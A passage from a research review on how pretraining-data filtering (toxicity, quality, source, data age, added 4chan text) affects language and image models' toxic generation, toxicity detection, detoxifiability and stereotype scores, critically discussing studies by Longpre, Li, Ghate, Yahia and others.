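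| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79 | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Inverse toxicity | 92 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Quality, 0.975 | 91 | +7.3 | −0.1 | +2.5 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84 | +10.4 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73 | +11.1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
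| Quality, 0.7 | 46 | +9.6 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Inverse quality | 73 | +9.7 | −0.9 | −3.1 |

### Less toxic output, worse detection

The strictest toxicity filter reduced the share of harmless prompts that drew at least one toxic continuation from 41.8 to 19.8 percent. The filtered model was still far from safe, since 55 percent of toxic prompts led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts, down from 84.6 percent without the filter.

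The average loss in detection looks small because scores barely changed on two of the four test sets. On the harder round of adversarial hate speech, the model's score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the test of subtle hostility, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. A model that has rarely seen abuse presumably has more trouble recognising it when it is written to look harmless. All these models had also trained on labelled examples of toxic text before the test, but this did not make up for what the filter had removed.

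Milder filters offer a better trade-off between reducing toxic generation and preserving detection. Moving the threshold from 1 (no filter) to 0.7 reduced toxic generation by 24 percent and detection by 1.6 percent. Tightening it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced toxic generation by another 17 points and detection by another 3.4 points. The trade-off was similar on the Pile but the effects were smaller, with a threshold of 0.3 reducing toxic generation by 31.1 percent and detection by 2.7 percent.

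The inverse filter had the opposite effect on all three outcomes. Removing the 8 percent of documents with the lowest toxicity scores gave better detection on every test set than any of the ordinary toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues recommend such filters for anyone who wants a model to recognise toxic text, such as a developer of moderation tools. But the strictest quality filter did about as well, averaging 90.3 over the four test sets against 90.1 for the inverse filter.

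The question-answering result matters most for curation benchmarks, because a benchmark that scored only question answering would consistently rank the more toxic models higher. The inverse toxicity filter gives the best question-answering performance, followed by the ordinary filters from most lenient to strictest. Ranking the same models from most to least toxic output gives the same order, except that the unfiltered model and the one trained with the most lenient filter tie.

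### Quality filters do not remove toxic text

Like the quality filters in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit, this one is a poor way to remove abuse. Longpre and colleagues found that in both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low ones. The clearest case is books, which are well edited but contain more swearing, violence and sex than most of the Pile's other sources. A filter that selects text resembling books will keep that content too. High-quality and low-quality documents hardly differed in profanity or sexual content.

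This fits the later finding in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) that quality classifiers improve models by discarding bad text rather than by selecting text that resembles the reference set. The study also found that the best cut-off depends on the training budget, so the thresholds in the table may not suit a larger model.

The quality filter improved question answering even though it removed between 9 and 54 percent of the data. Performance improved most on academic and biomedical questions, by about 6 percent at the most lenient threshold, even though text in these fields tends to get low quality scores. Performance on questions about books fell at every threshold, but this category contains only one dataset.

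Detection also improved, except at the most lenient threshold, where it was flat. (A caption in the paper states that quality filtering makes detection worse, but the numbers below it show the opposite.)

The increase in toxic generation from quality filters, the study's most quoted surprise, is much less certain than the reduction from toxicity filters. Longpre and colleagues report two different sets of results for the unfiltered C4 model, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. On prompts that mention identity groups, the model's rate of toxic continuations is 3.9 percent in the first set and 3.4 percent in the second. Measured against the first set, the quality filters raised toxic generation by about 3 to 6 percent instead of 7 to 11 percent.

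The inverse quality filter is a further reason for doubt, because it removed the best documents instead of the worst and toxic generation again rose by about a tenth. Longpre and colleagues take this to mean that one dimension of quality cannot explain the behaviour, which may be right. But all five quality-filtered models share a single unfiltered baseline. If that baseline happened to be slightly less toxic than a typical unfiltered model, every filter would seem to increase toxicity, whichever documents it removed.

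Other results in the study suggest that differences of this size could arise by chance. Removing Wikipedia, which makes up only 2 percent of the Pile, raised the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation from 45.4 to 49.4 percent. The quality filters raised it by 2 to 4 percentage points. It seems safe to conclude that this quality filter does not reduce toxic generation, but it would take several runs of each model to establish whether the filter increases it.

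That weaker conclusion still matters for DataComp-LM, because its best baseline uses a far stricter quality filter than any of these and its headline scores would not show an increase in toxic output.

### Removing whole sources

Developers also shape a dataset by choosing its sources. Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine groups of sources and, for each group, trained a model on the Pile without it. The table shows results for six of these models as percent changes from the model trained on the full dataset.

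| Source removed | Data left | Toxic generation | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 73 | −2.1 | −1.9 | −4.8 |
| Books | 93 | −6.2 | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 93 | −5.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Wikipedia | 98 | +4.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Research papers | 87 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 81 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Books and the two kinds of web page contain the most toxic text. Removing any one of them from the training data made a model generate less toxic text but also recognise it less well, as the toxicity filters did. Removing books is a poor way to reduce toxicity, though. A Perspective filter with a threshold of 0.7 removed slightly more of the Pile (9 percent), but it reduced toxic generation three times as much and weakened detection less.

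Removing a source of training data did not reliably hurt question answering on the same subject. The model trained without books did slightly better on questions about books and 6.3 percent worse on questions about web text. Longpre and colleagues suggest that varied sources matter more than matching the training data to the test, because the large web collections and the books already cover most subjects.

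### The age of the data

A curator also decides when to collect data, or which years of an archive to use. Longpre and colleagues built four versions of C4 from everything Common Crawl had collected by 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a model on each. They tested the models on five tasks whose examples have dates: identifying which newspaper published an article, summarising news, guessing political affiliation from tweets, classifying the people and organisations that tweets mention, and telling apart papers from two AI conferences.

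Let $S_{p,f,e}$ be the score of a model with pretraining data from year $p$ and fine-tuning data from year $f$ on test examples from year $e$. Let $p^*$ be the pretraining year that matches the test year, or the closest one available. The loss from using year $p$ instead is

$$D(p,e) = -\left(S_{p,f,e} - S_{p^*,f,e}\right)\times\text{sign}(p-e)$$

The last factor makes a drop in accuracy positive when the pretraining data is newer than the test data and negative when it is older. If accuracy falls in both directions, plotting the values against the gap in years gives a rising line. Temporal degradation is the slope of that line, the number of points lost per year of mismatch.

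In one example, the models were fine-tuned on articles from 2016 and had to identify the publisher of articles from the same year. The model pretrained on 2016 data scored 89.6 percent, and those pretrained on data from 2013, 2019 and 2022 scored 87.6, 84.8 and 86.1 percent. The 2016 model did best, but the 2019 model did worse than the 2022 one even though its data was closer in time to the articles, so the trend is clearer in the averages than in individual results.

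Across the five tasks, performance fell by an average of 0.41 points for each year of mismatch in the pretraining data and 2.84 points for each year in the fine-tuning data, about seven times as much. But developers can replace fine-tuning data cheaply, while the pretraining data stays fixed, and fine-tuning on data from the right year did not remove the loss from mismatched pretraining data. If the trend is linear, a ten-year mismatch in pretraining data would lower performance by about four points, more than most of the filters' effects on question answering.

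Models did worse whether the test was older or newer than their data, but they lost more when it was newer. A curation benchmark whose tests come from one period will therefore give a small advantage to filters that favour pages from that period. This may not show up in small-scale trials. With models of 20 million parameters, the average effect of pretraining age was only 0.08 points per year, and it wasn't statistically significant on every task.

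Longpre and colleagues' age experiment tested only accuracy on dated tasks, not whether older data makes a model more toxic. The link between age and toxicity comes from corpus statistics, which show slightly lower Perspective toxicity scores in more recent versions of C4. This may be because the web became a little more polite, because Common Crawl collected different sites, or because Perspective is better at recognising insults from the years its training comments came from.

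### One classifier as filter and judge

This study relies on Perspective for too many steps. It used Perspective both to filter documents and to classify the models' output as toxic or not, and the RealToxicityPrompts excerpts had already been labelled with it.

Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective wrongly flags some neutral text as toxic. If it gave high scores to harmless sentences about gay people, the filter would remove those sentences, the model would write fewer of them, and Perspective would score the model's output as less toxic. The study would then record an improvement even if the amount of abuse had not changed. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which studies another detoxification method, also filters with the classifier that later judges the output, and describes this as the best case for filtering.

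C4's word list is independent of Perspective, and it still reduced toxic generation by about a quarter on C4 and by 28 percent on the Pile. The reduction therefore can't come entirely from using the same classifier to filter the training data and score the output. But the shared classifier does make it hard to compare the two filters. On C4, Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 achieved nearly the same reduction as the word list while removing a third less text. Perspective may be the better filter, or it may only be better at predicting its own scores.

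Judging the output with an unrelated classifier or human readers would have helped settle the question. Perspective's owners can also change it without notice, and Longpre and colleagues cite a later study showing that this makes toxicity results hard to reproduce.

The detection tests avoid this problem because they use labels from other datasets, so the loss in detection is better established than the exact size of the reduction in toxic generation.

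### Less data or different data

As in DataComp, stricter filters presumably meant that models repeated more of their training data, since Longpre and colleagues list a single number of training steps for all the large models. They did not train control models on random subsets the same size as the filtered datasets, and they acknowledge that lost data may explain the toxicity filters' effect on question answering.

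The loss of training data probably does not explain why toxicity filtering made models worse at detecting toxicity. The strictest toxicity filter removed 39 percent of C4 and detection fell by 5.2 percent, but the strictest quality filter removed more than half and detection improved. Removing code and mathematics, a fifth of the Pile, made almost no difference to detection.

Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, included the missing control in a much smaller experiment. They trained small BERT-type models, which fill in gaps in sentences, on about 100 million words of text in which 3.39 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences made the models less likely to prefer stereotyped sentences to anti-stereotyped ones, and slightly lowered their language skills. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered their skills about as much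 but did not reduce stereotyping as much. The loss of skill therefore seems to come from having less text overall, and the drop in stereotyping from removing toxic text in particular. They did not measure toxic generation, and the models are too small to show whether the same holds for larger ones.

Trhlik and colleagues also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences while keeping their meaning. This slightly improved the models' skills but reduced stereotyping surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewritten text may have carried over the larger model's biases.

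Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once, because of the cost, and used only English data. They also did not test how well the models handle different dialects, although this would have taken little extra work once the models were trained. Toxicity filters can remove a disproportionate amount of dialect text, and they cite earlier work in which detoxification made models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities.

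### Adding toxic text on purpose

Contrary to common practice, Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize toxicity detection when choosing pretraining data, because toxic generation can be reduced after pretraining. Li and colleagues tested a stronger version of this idea, that a model is easier to detoxify if it has seen more toxic text.

Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, so that moving along the direction means "more toxic". Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other:

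$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

Here $v_i$ is the unit vector in the direction of concept $i$. An entanglement of 0 means one can change the concept without affecting the others, and 1 means the concept shares a direction with another. If toxicity is highly entangled, suppressing it will damage unrelated abilities.

They first tested this on a toy network with four dimensions and 12 artificial concepts, each a short repeating sequence. With $N$ concepts in $M$ dimensions, the largest entanglement cannot be lower than

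$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

which is 0.43 here. The trained networks were well above that, at around 0.8 for most concepts. A concept that was rare in the training data was more entangled still, and its entanglement fell towards the average as its share of the data rose. This suggests that removing toxic text from a corpus could leave a model with a poorly separated concept of toxicity.

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Every version used the same C4 data, about 20 billion tokens. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, in proportions from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 percentage points, and trained two models at each proportion. Because the C4 data stayed constant, any harm comes from the added posts and not from a loss of clean text.

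General ability hardly changed. With the total amount of training held equal, accuracy on the MMLU exam rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan data to 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan data, then fell to 31.4 percent with 25 percent. All these scores are not far above chance, so the differences mean little. Toxicity detection improved steadily as the share of 4chan data grew, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results.

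Li and colleagues examined the representation directly by training simple linear classifiers, called probes, to classify texts as toxic or not from the activations of a single attention head, a small component of the network. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model with 4chan data also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, which matters because some detoxification methods act on only the few heads with the most accurate probes. Among the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, Li and colleagues counted about 6 toxic ones without 4chan data and 11 with it.

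These differences are in the expected direction but small. They measure only how easily a probe can find toxicity, not entanglement in the language models, so extending the toy network's result to Olmo-1B is partly an analogy.

### Toxicity before and after detoxification

Li and colleagues tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful and unbiased text. Another was steering, which shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxicity direction during generation, at a strength the user can set. They also tried two common forms of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example responses, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the better of two responses.

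The table compares models trained with no 4chan data and with 10 percent 4chan data, the share that worked best with steering. In each pair, the model without 4chan data comes first. The toxicity scores again come from Perspective and run from 0 to 100. The prompts come from ToxiGen, which concerns demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

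| Detoxification method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
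| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the model trained on clean data alone before detoxification, but less toxic after any of the detoxification methods.

Strong steering produced the most impressive numbers, but they are the least useful in practice because the model with 4chan data also became much worse at predicting text. A fairer comparison matches the two models on prediction error, which was similar for strong steering of the clean model (2.88) and medium steering of the 4chan model (2.85). In this comparison, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The probes used texts from ToxiGen, and if the steering directions came from the same texts, that could partly explain why the results differ between the two test sets.

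The DPO results are the best evidence for the hypothesis. After DPO, the two models had nearly the same prediction error, but the 4chan model was much less toxic on both sets. For supervised fine-tuning, the benefit was only two points. With DPO, toxicity was lowest with 10 to 15 percent toxic data and rose again at 20 percent.

4chan posts differ from C4 in more than toxicity. They are also short, informal and conversational, much like the text that the models had to produce in some of the tests. The experiment compares adding 4chan with adding nothing, so it can't show that the posts helped because they were toxic. Adding the same quantity of posts from a polite forum would have been a useful control.

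Li and colleagues show that a base model's toxicity can be a bad guide to its toxicity after post-training. Two small models per dose of toxic data and a single source of toxic text cannot settle whether to filter such data, though they call their result a definitive answer.

For comparison, Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that keeps every document but labels it as toxic or non-toxic, then asks the finished model for non-toxic text. This reduced the ToxiGen score to 19.0, lower than DPO on either model, but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 30.1.

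### When to measure toxicity

Based on the two studies, a benchmark would rank clean data above the dataset with 10 percent 4chan posts if it tested base models, but far below it if it applied a standard round of DPO first.

The best argument for measuring a filter's effects after post-training is that most people use post-trained models. Developers plan pretraining and post-training together. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other "not safe for work" content from a language model's pretraining data and then training the model separately on safety principles. The combined result matters to that model's users, and a test of the base model might not predict it.

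Results after post-training depend on the post-training method. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the advantage of the 10 percent dose on RealToxicityPrompts was 2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 17 after DPO. A benchmark that used only one method would partly rank datasets by how well they suit that method.

A model with low toxicity after post-training may still be able to produce toxic text. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes earlier work which found that DPO leaves the components behind toxic output in place and makes the model bypass them. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights may be able to undo the bypass with further training, so the base model's toxicity remains a risk after post-training if the model is released openly.

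Further training can also bring out differences that earlier tests did not show. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found that models with nearly identical scores after instruction training became less likely to refuse harmful requests during the next stage, and that the size of the drop depended on the last data they saw in pretraining. Friedrich and colleagues found that fine-tuning text-to-image models eroded part of the benefit of filtering.

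It therefore makes sense to measure toxic generation in the base model and again after at least two standard kinds of post-training, and to report prediction error alongside it. Toxicity detection needs a separate test because it improved with more toxic data in both studies, and neither measure of toxic generation would reveal a decline in detection.

### Newer evidence

No direct replication of either study seems to have appeared in 2026, so the central results still come from models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. In the closest recent test, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered a different kind of content. They removed medical text from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and tested whether the models could still learn to refuse medical questions. If Li and colleagues' argument applied to all unwanted content,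 filtering should have made these refusals harder to learn.

How well a model learned to refuse medical questions but not ordinary requests depended on the filtering method. When whole documents were removed, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. When only medical words and phrases were removed, the model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without a notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. Probes distinguished medical from non-medical text only slightly less well in the filtered models than in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as model size increased.

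Rathi and Radford argue that this does not contradict the results on toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical terms can recognise them by their unfamiliarity, which is all it needs to refuse. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words in a hostile way, so a model can't recognise it by unfamiliarity. They supported this explanation with a harder task, distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The filtered models struggled with it, presumably because both kinds of text were unfamiliar.

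*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text related to biological weapons, proposes a similar division. It suggests that "bad data" helps only with tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge.

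## Social bias and cultural knowledge compared across many training datasets

The experiments so far changed one or two filters at a time. Other researchers have compared models trained on dozens of datasets, so they can check whether the datasets that produce more capable models also produce more biased ones. The largest such study of image models concludes that they often do, but its evidence does not fully support that conclusion. In language models, two kinds of quality filter designed to raise capability seem to move stereotype scores in opposite directions.

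### Embedding association tests

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) tested 131 CLIP models, which covered 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. It used embedding association tests, which adapt a psychological test of implicit attitudes to neural networks. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an image or text. The tests compare how close the embeddings of two groups of items, such as flowers and insects, are to the embeddings of pleasant and unpleasant things.

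Let $A$ be a set of pleasant items and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones. The association of an item $w$ is its average cosine similarity to the pleasant items minus its average similarity to the unpleasant ones:

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size $d$ compares the associations of two groups, $X$ and $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B) - \text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

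Suppose a test has two flowers and two insects. One flower has an average similarity of 0.25 to pleasant words and 0.20 to unpleasant ones, so its association is 0.05. The other flower has an association of 0.01, and the insects have 0.01 and −0.03. The group means are 0.03 and −0.01, the standard deviation of all four values is 0.028, and $d$ is 0.04/0.028, or about 1.4. If all four associations were ten times smaller, $d$ would be the same, because $d$ measures how cleanly the model separates the groups. It can therefore be large even when the differences in similarity are tiny.

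The 26 tests cover five comparisons, using pictures, text or both. The table gives the average effect size for each comparison and its significant correlations with performance on 35 classification and retrieval tasks. A positive effect size means that the model associates the first group more strongly with pleasantness than the second.

| Comparison | Mean $d$ (standard deviation) | Correlation with performance |
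|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | 1.34 (0.45) | 0.44 to 0.69 |
| Instruments, weapons | 1.49 (0.39) | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Women, men | 0.36 (0.46) | −0.51 with pictures of people and pleasant or unpleasant words, −0.27 with text only |
| European American, African American | 0.25 (0.55) | 0.35 with pictures only |
| Young, old | 0.01 (0.74) | none reported |

The largest positive correlations with performance are, by far, for flowers and musical instruments. People also find flowers more pleasant than insects, so a model that learns this as it gets better at recognising things is hardly a social harm. For race, only the picture-only test shows a clear positive correlation with performance.

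The gender results show the opposite trend. More capable models associated pleasantness less with women and more with men. The average model started out favouring women, so in many models this change may simply have brought the two groups closer together, although Ghate and colleagues interpret it as a possible new stereotype. A correlation can't show whether a model has become more even-handed or has started to favour men.

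### Dataset, architecture and size

To find out what predicts the effect sizes, Ghate and colleagues fitted a regression to all 3,406 results (131 models times 26 tests):

$$d = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(\text{parameters}) + \beta_{\text{architecture}} + \beta_{\text{dataset}} + \beta_4\log(\text{dataset size}) + u + \varepsilon$$

The term $u$ gives each type of test its own average and its own sensitivity to model and dataset size, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The regression groups the datasets into families and compares each family with CC12M, a collection of 12 million pairs.

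| Dataset family | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DFN | 0.608 | 0.380 to 0.835 |
| CommonPool (DataComp's pool) | 0.399 | 0.191 to 0.608 |
| WebLI | 0.387 | 0.149 to 0.625 |
| DataComp (filtered) | 0.360 | 0.149 to 0.571 |
| OpenAI's original CLIP data | 0.351 | 0.161 to 0.541 |
| LAION | 0.333 | 0.125 to 0.541 |
| MetaCLIP | 0.314 | 0.096 to 0.532 |

No architecture had a significant effect at the 1 percent level, and neither did the number of parameters, so the dataset was the best predictor. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili et al., 2025), an audit of CLIP-type models, similarly found that the source of the training data mattered most and that bigger models or datasets were not automatically fairer.

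DFN, the family with the highest coefficient, comes from data filtering networks, neural networks trained to pick good image-caption pairs from DataComp's pool, CommonPool. Ghate and colleagues conclude that such filters increase social bias more than simpler ones do. The table only partly supports this. DataComp's filtered datasets have a slightly lower coefficient than CommonPool, but some versions of CommonPool had also been filtered, so this doesn't strictly compare filtered with unfiltered data. DFN's interval overlaps all the others in the table, and the paper reports no direct test of DFN against the pool.

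CC12M, the least biased dataset on this measure, is also heavily curated. Its makers filtered out offensive content and replaced people's names with a placeholder. This suggests that the effect of curation may depend on its purpose.

The coefficient is also hard to interpret as social bias, because the regression pools all 26 tests and eight of them are about flowers or instruments. These eight can't explain the whole coefficient, since their effect sizes would have to rise by about 2 on average, the maximum for an effect size, to produce 0.608 on their own. But a rise of 0.5 would account for a quarter of it. Also, a higher $d$ does not always mean more bias. On the picture tests of age, the average model favoured older people, so an increase in $d$ would at first reduce that bias.

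An observational comparison like this cannot show how the same models would have turned out if trained on unfiltered data, because the regression adjusts only for the differences it includes. Dataset size is especially hard to separate from dataset family, since each family contains only a few sizes. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size at their 1 percent threshold, though the effect would have been significant at the more common 5 percent threshold. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, a study of 43 CLIP models, linked some biases to dataset size. Human-like impressions of a stranger's trustworthiness or sexuality from a face appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset.

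### A different test, the opposite ranking

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 image-text models trained on 24 datasets and found that curated data was associated with less bias. The tests measure whether a model relies on misleading cues. In CelebA, the model classifies people as blond or not blond, and blond men are rare. In UrbanCars, it distinguishes city cars from country cars in composite pictures, some of which show a country car on a city street beside a traffic light. Both tests are scored by worst-group accuracy.

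Models trained on DFN-5B, from the dataset family with the highest bias coefficient, had the best average worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 86.2 percent, and the best ImageNet accuracy. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a later dataset built with the same kind of filter, had the highest average, 78.7 percent. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which Sarridis and colleagues describe as unfiltered and of similar size, averaged 54.1 percent.

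They go too far in attributing this gap of nearly 25 points to curation alone. DFNDR also uses dataset reinforcement, and the averages come from different sets of models. In a better-controlled comparison of seven groups of models, where the models in each group share a model family, image resolution and patch size, curated and larger datasets also tended to do better, but the differences were less pronounced.

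The two studies can both be right. A filter that removes mismatched captions helps a model learn what words and pictures mean. The model can then recognise a jeep on a city street, but it also separates pleasant things from unpleasant ones more cleanly, which raises $d$. Whether this counts as more bias or less depends on the test, so a benchmark with only one of these tests could rank the same filter first or last, depending on which one it used.

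ImageNet ranking is not a good substitute for measuring worst-group accuracy on CelebA or UrbanCars. Its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.68 on CelebA but only 0.27 on UrbanCars. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1 and 83.0 percent scored 86.4 and 31.2 percent on UrbanCars.

It is also unclear how much a bias in CLIP matters once developers build on the model. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found that associations in the embeddings carry over when the same model retrieves images. But *From Global to Local* (2025) found that when developers attach different CLIP models to a frozen language model and train the combination, the new representations converge, which reduces the effect of the original bias. It also found that one CLIP model can show different levels of bias on different samples from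 the same distribution, so the choice of test images could also change a ranking.

### Twenty-five language datasets, one training recipe

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a better-controlled comparison for language models. It uses DataDecide, a public suite of models that differ in their training data but share an architecture and a training budget. The paper compares 25 data recipes, using one model of about a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens for each.

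They measured bias with two collections of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. One pair in CrowS-Pairs is "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. Let $\ell$ be the logarithm of a sentence's probability divided by its length in bytes. If pair $i$ consists of a stereotyped sentence $s_i$ and an alternative $a_i$, the score over $N$ pairs is

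$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\ell(s_i) > \ell(a_i)\big]$$

A score of 50 nominally means no preference. The version of CrowS-Pairs used has 1,677 pairs and covers subjects such as race, gender, religion, age and disability. StereoSet's single-sentence part has 2,106 items on race, profession, gender and religion.

The table gives the scores for two datasets before and after further filtering, with 95 percent confidence intervals. Falcon+CC combines two collections of web pages. The DCLM classifier is a replica of DataComp-LM's quality filter, and the FineWeb-Edu classifier selects educational text.

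| Training data | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon+CC | 56.05 (53.67–58.41) | 61.68 (59.61–63.75) |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by DCLM classifier | 59.75 (57.38–62.07) | 63.68 (61.62–65.73) |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.15 (56.78–61.48) | 61.92 (59.85–63.99) |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by DCLM classifier | 57.30 (54.92–59.65) | 62.92 (60.86–64.98) |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.40 (53.01–57.76) | 60.30 (58.22–62.39) |
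| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.00 (49.60–54.38) | 59.97 (57.88–62.06) |

Keeping only the 10 percent of text that the DCLM classifier scored highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on Falcon+CC and lowered it by 1.85 points on DCLM-Baseline. On StereoSet, the same filter raised the scores for both, by 2.00 and 1.00 points respectively. Yahia and colleagues conclude that a filter's effect depends on the corpus. They may well be right, particularly since DCLM-Baseline had already been through a similar filter, so the second pass could remove only text that the first had accepted. But the differences are small enough that chance could also explain most of them.

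### How much the random seed matters

The confidence intervals in the table reflect only the limited number of test sentences. They do not include variation between training runs caused by the random seed, which sets a model's initial weights and the order of its data. Yahia and colleagues estimated this variation from ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same data with different seeds. The standard deviation of the models' scores was 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet.

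If the DataDecide models vary as much, the difference between two single runs on identical data would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 1.21$, or about 1.7 points, on CrowS-Pairs and about 1.2 points on StereoSet. The 3.70-point rise is a little over two standard deviations, which suggests a real difference, but less strongly given how many pairs of recipes could be compared. The 1.85-point fall and both StereoSet changes could easily be noise. The Pythia models are smaller and trained on different data, so the noise in the DataDecide models could be higher or lower.

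Across the 25 recipes, the standard deviation was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet. Under the same assumption, about half the variance between recipes would come from the seed rather than the data.

Scores for single types of bias are even less reliable. Physical appearance has only 72 pairs, and its score ranged over 19.44 points (14 pairs) across the ten seeds but only 15.28 points across the 25 recipes. Gender is more promising, since its CrowS-Pairs score varied twice as much across recipes as across seeds, but its StereoSet score varied about as much across both.

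The effect of the FineWeb-Edu classifier is less likely to be seed noise. Using it to keep the top 3 percent of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7.15 points, about four times the standard deviation expected from the seed. All four versions of this filter that Yahia and colleagues tested scored lower than DCLM-Baseline on both benchmarks.

This is good evidence that some filters change stereotype scores, but a low score isn't necessarily an improvement. Educational text may contain fewer stereotypes, or a model trained on little informal writing may handle the everyday sentences in the test less well. In the audits of dialect coverage, African American Language's share of FineWeb's educational subset was only about a thirtieth of its share of the full corpus. A benchmark that measured only stereotypes might therefore give a good score to a filter that had almost eliminated a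 dialect.

### Do better datasets produce more stereotyping?

Yahia and colleagues compare the recipes only on bias, so they do not directly test whether bias is linked to language ability, but some of their results suggest it is. Within a single training run of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, bias scores rose with the ability to predict the last word of a passage. The correlation over 40 checkpoints was 0.90 for CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 for StereoSet. Most of the rise came in the first 7 percent of pretraining.

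They also traced stereotypes back to the training text. For each test item, they compared how often the group appeared near the stereotyped word and near the alternative word in a sample of the corpus. After adjusting for word frequency and sentence length, they found that the model tended to favour the stereotype more when the stereotyped pairing was relatively more common in the sample. This correlation was absent before training and consistently significant from step 2,000 onwards. A dataset that teaches a model more about how people write will presumably also teach it more stereotypes.

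When DCLM-Baseline was mixed with Dolma 1.7, the CrowS-Pairs score rose with every 25-point increase in the share of DCLM-Baseline, from 56.17 at 0 percent to 59.15 at 100 percent. But the StereoSet score was highest at 75 percent DCLM-Baseline (63.49), higher than for either corpus alone.

The FineWeb-Edu results count against a general rule, because that classifier was also designed to improve capability. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on data selected by adapted versions of the two classifiers performed similarly overall. If the stereotype results hold up, a developer could get quite different stereotype scores from two filters that are about equally good for capability.

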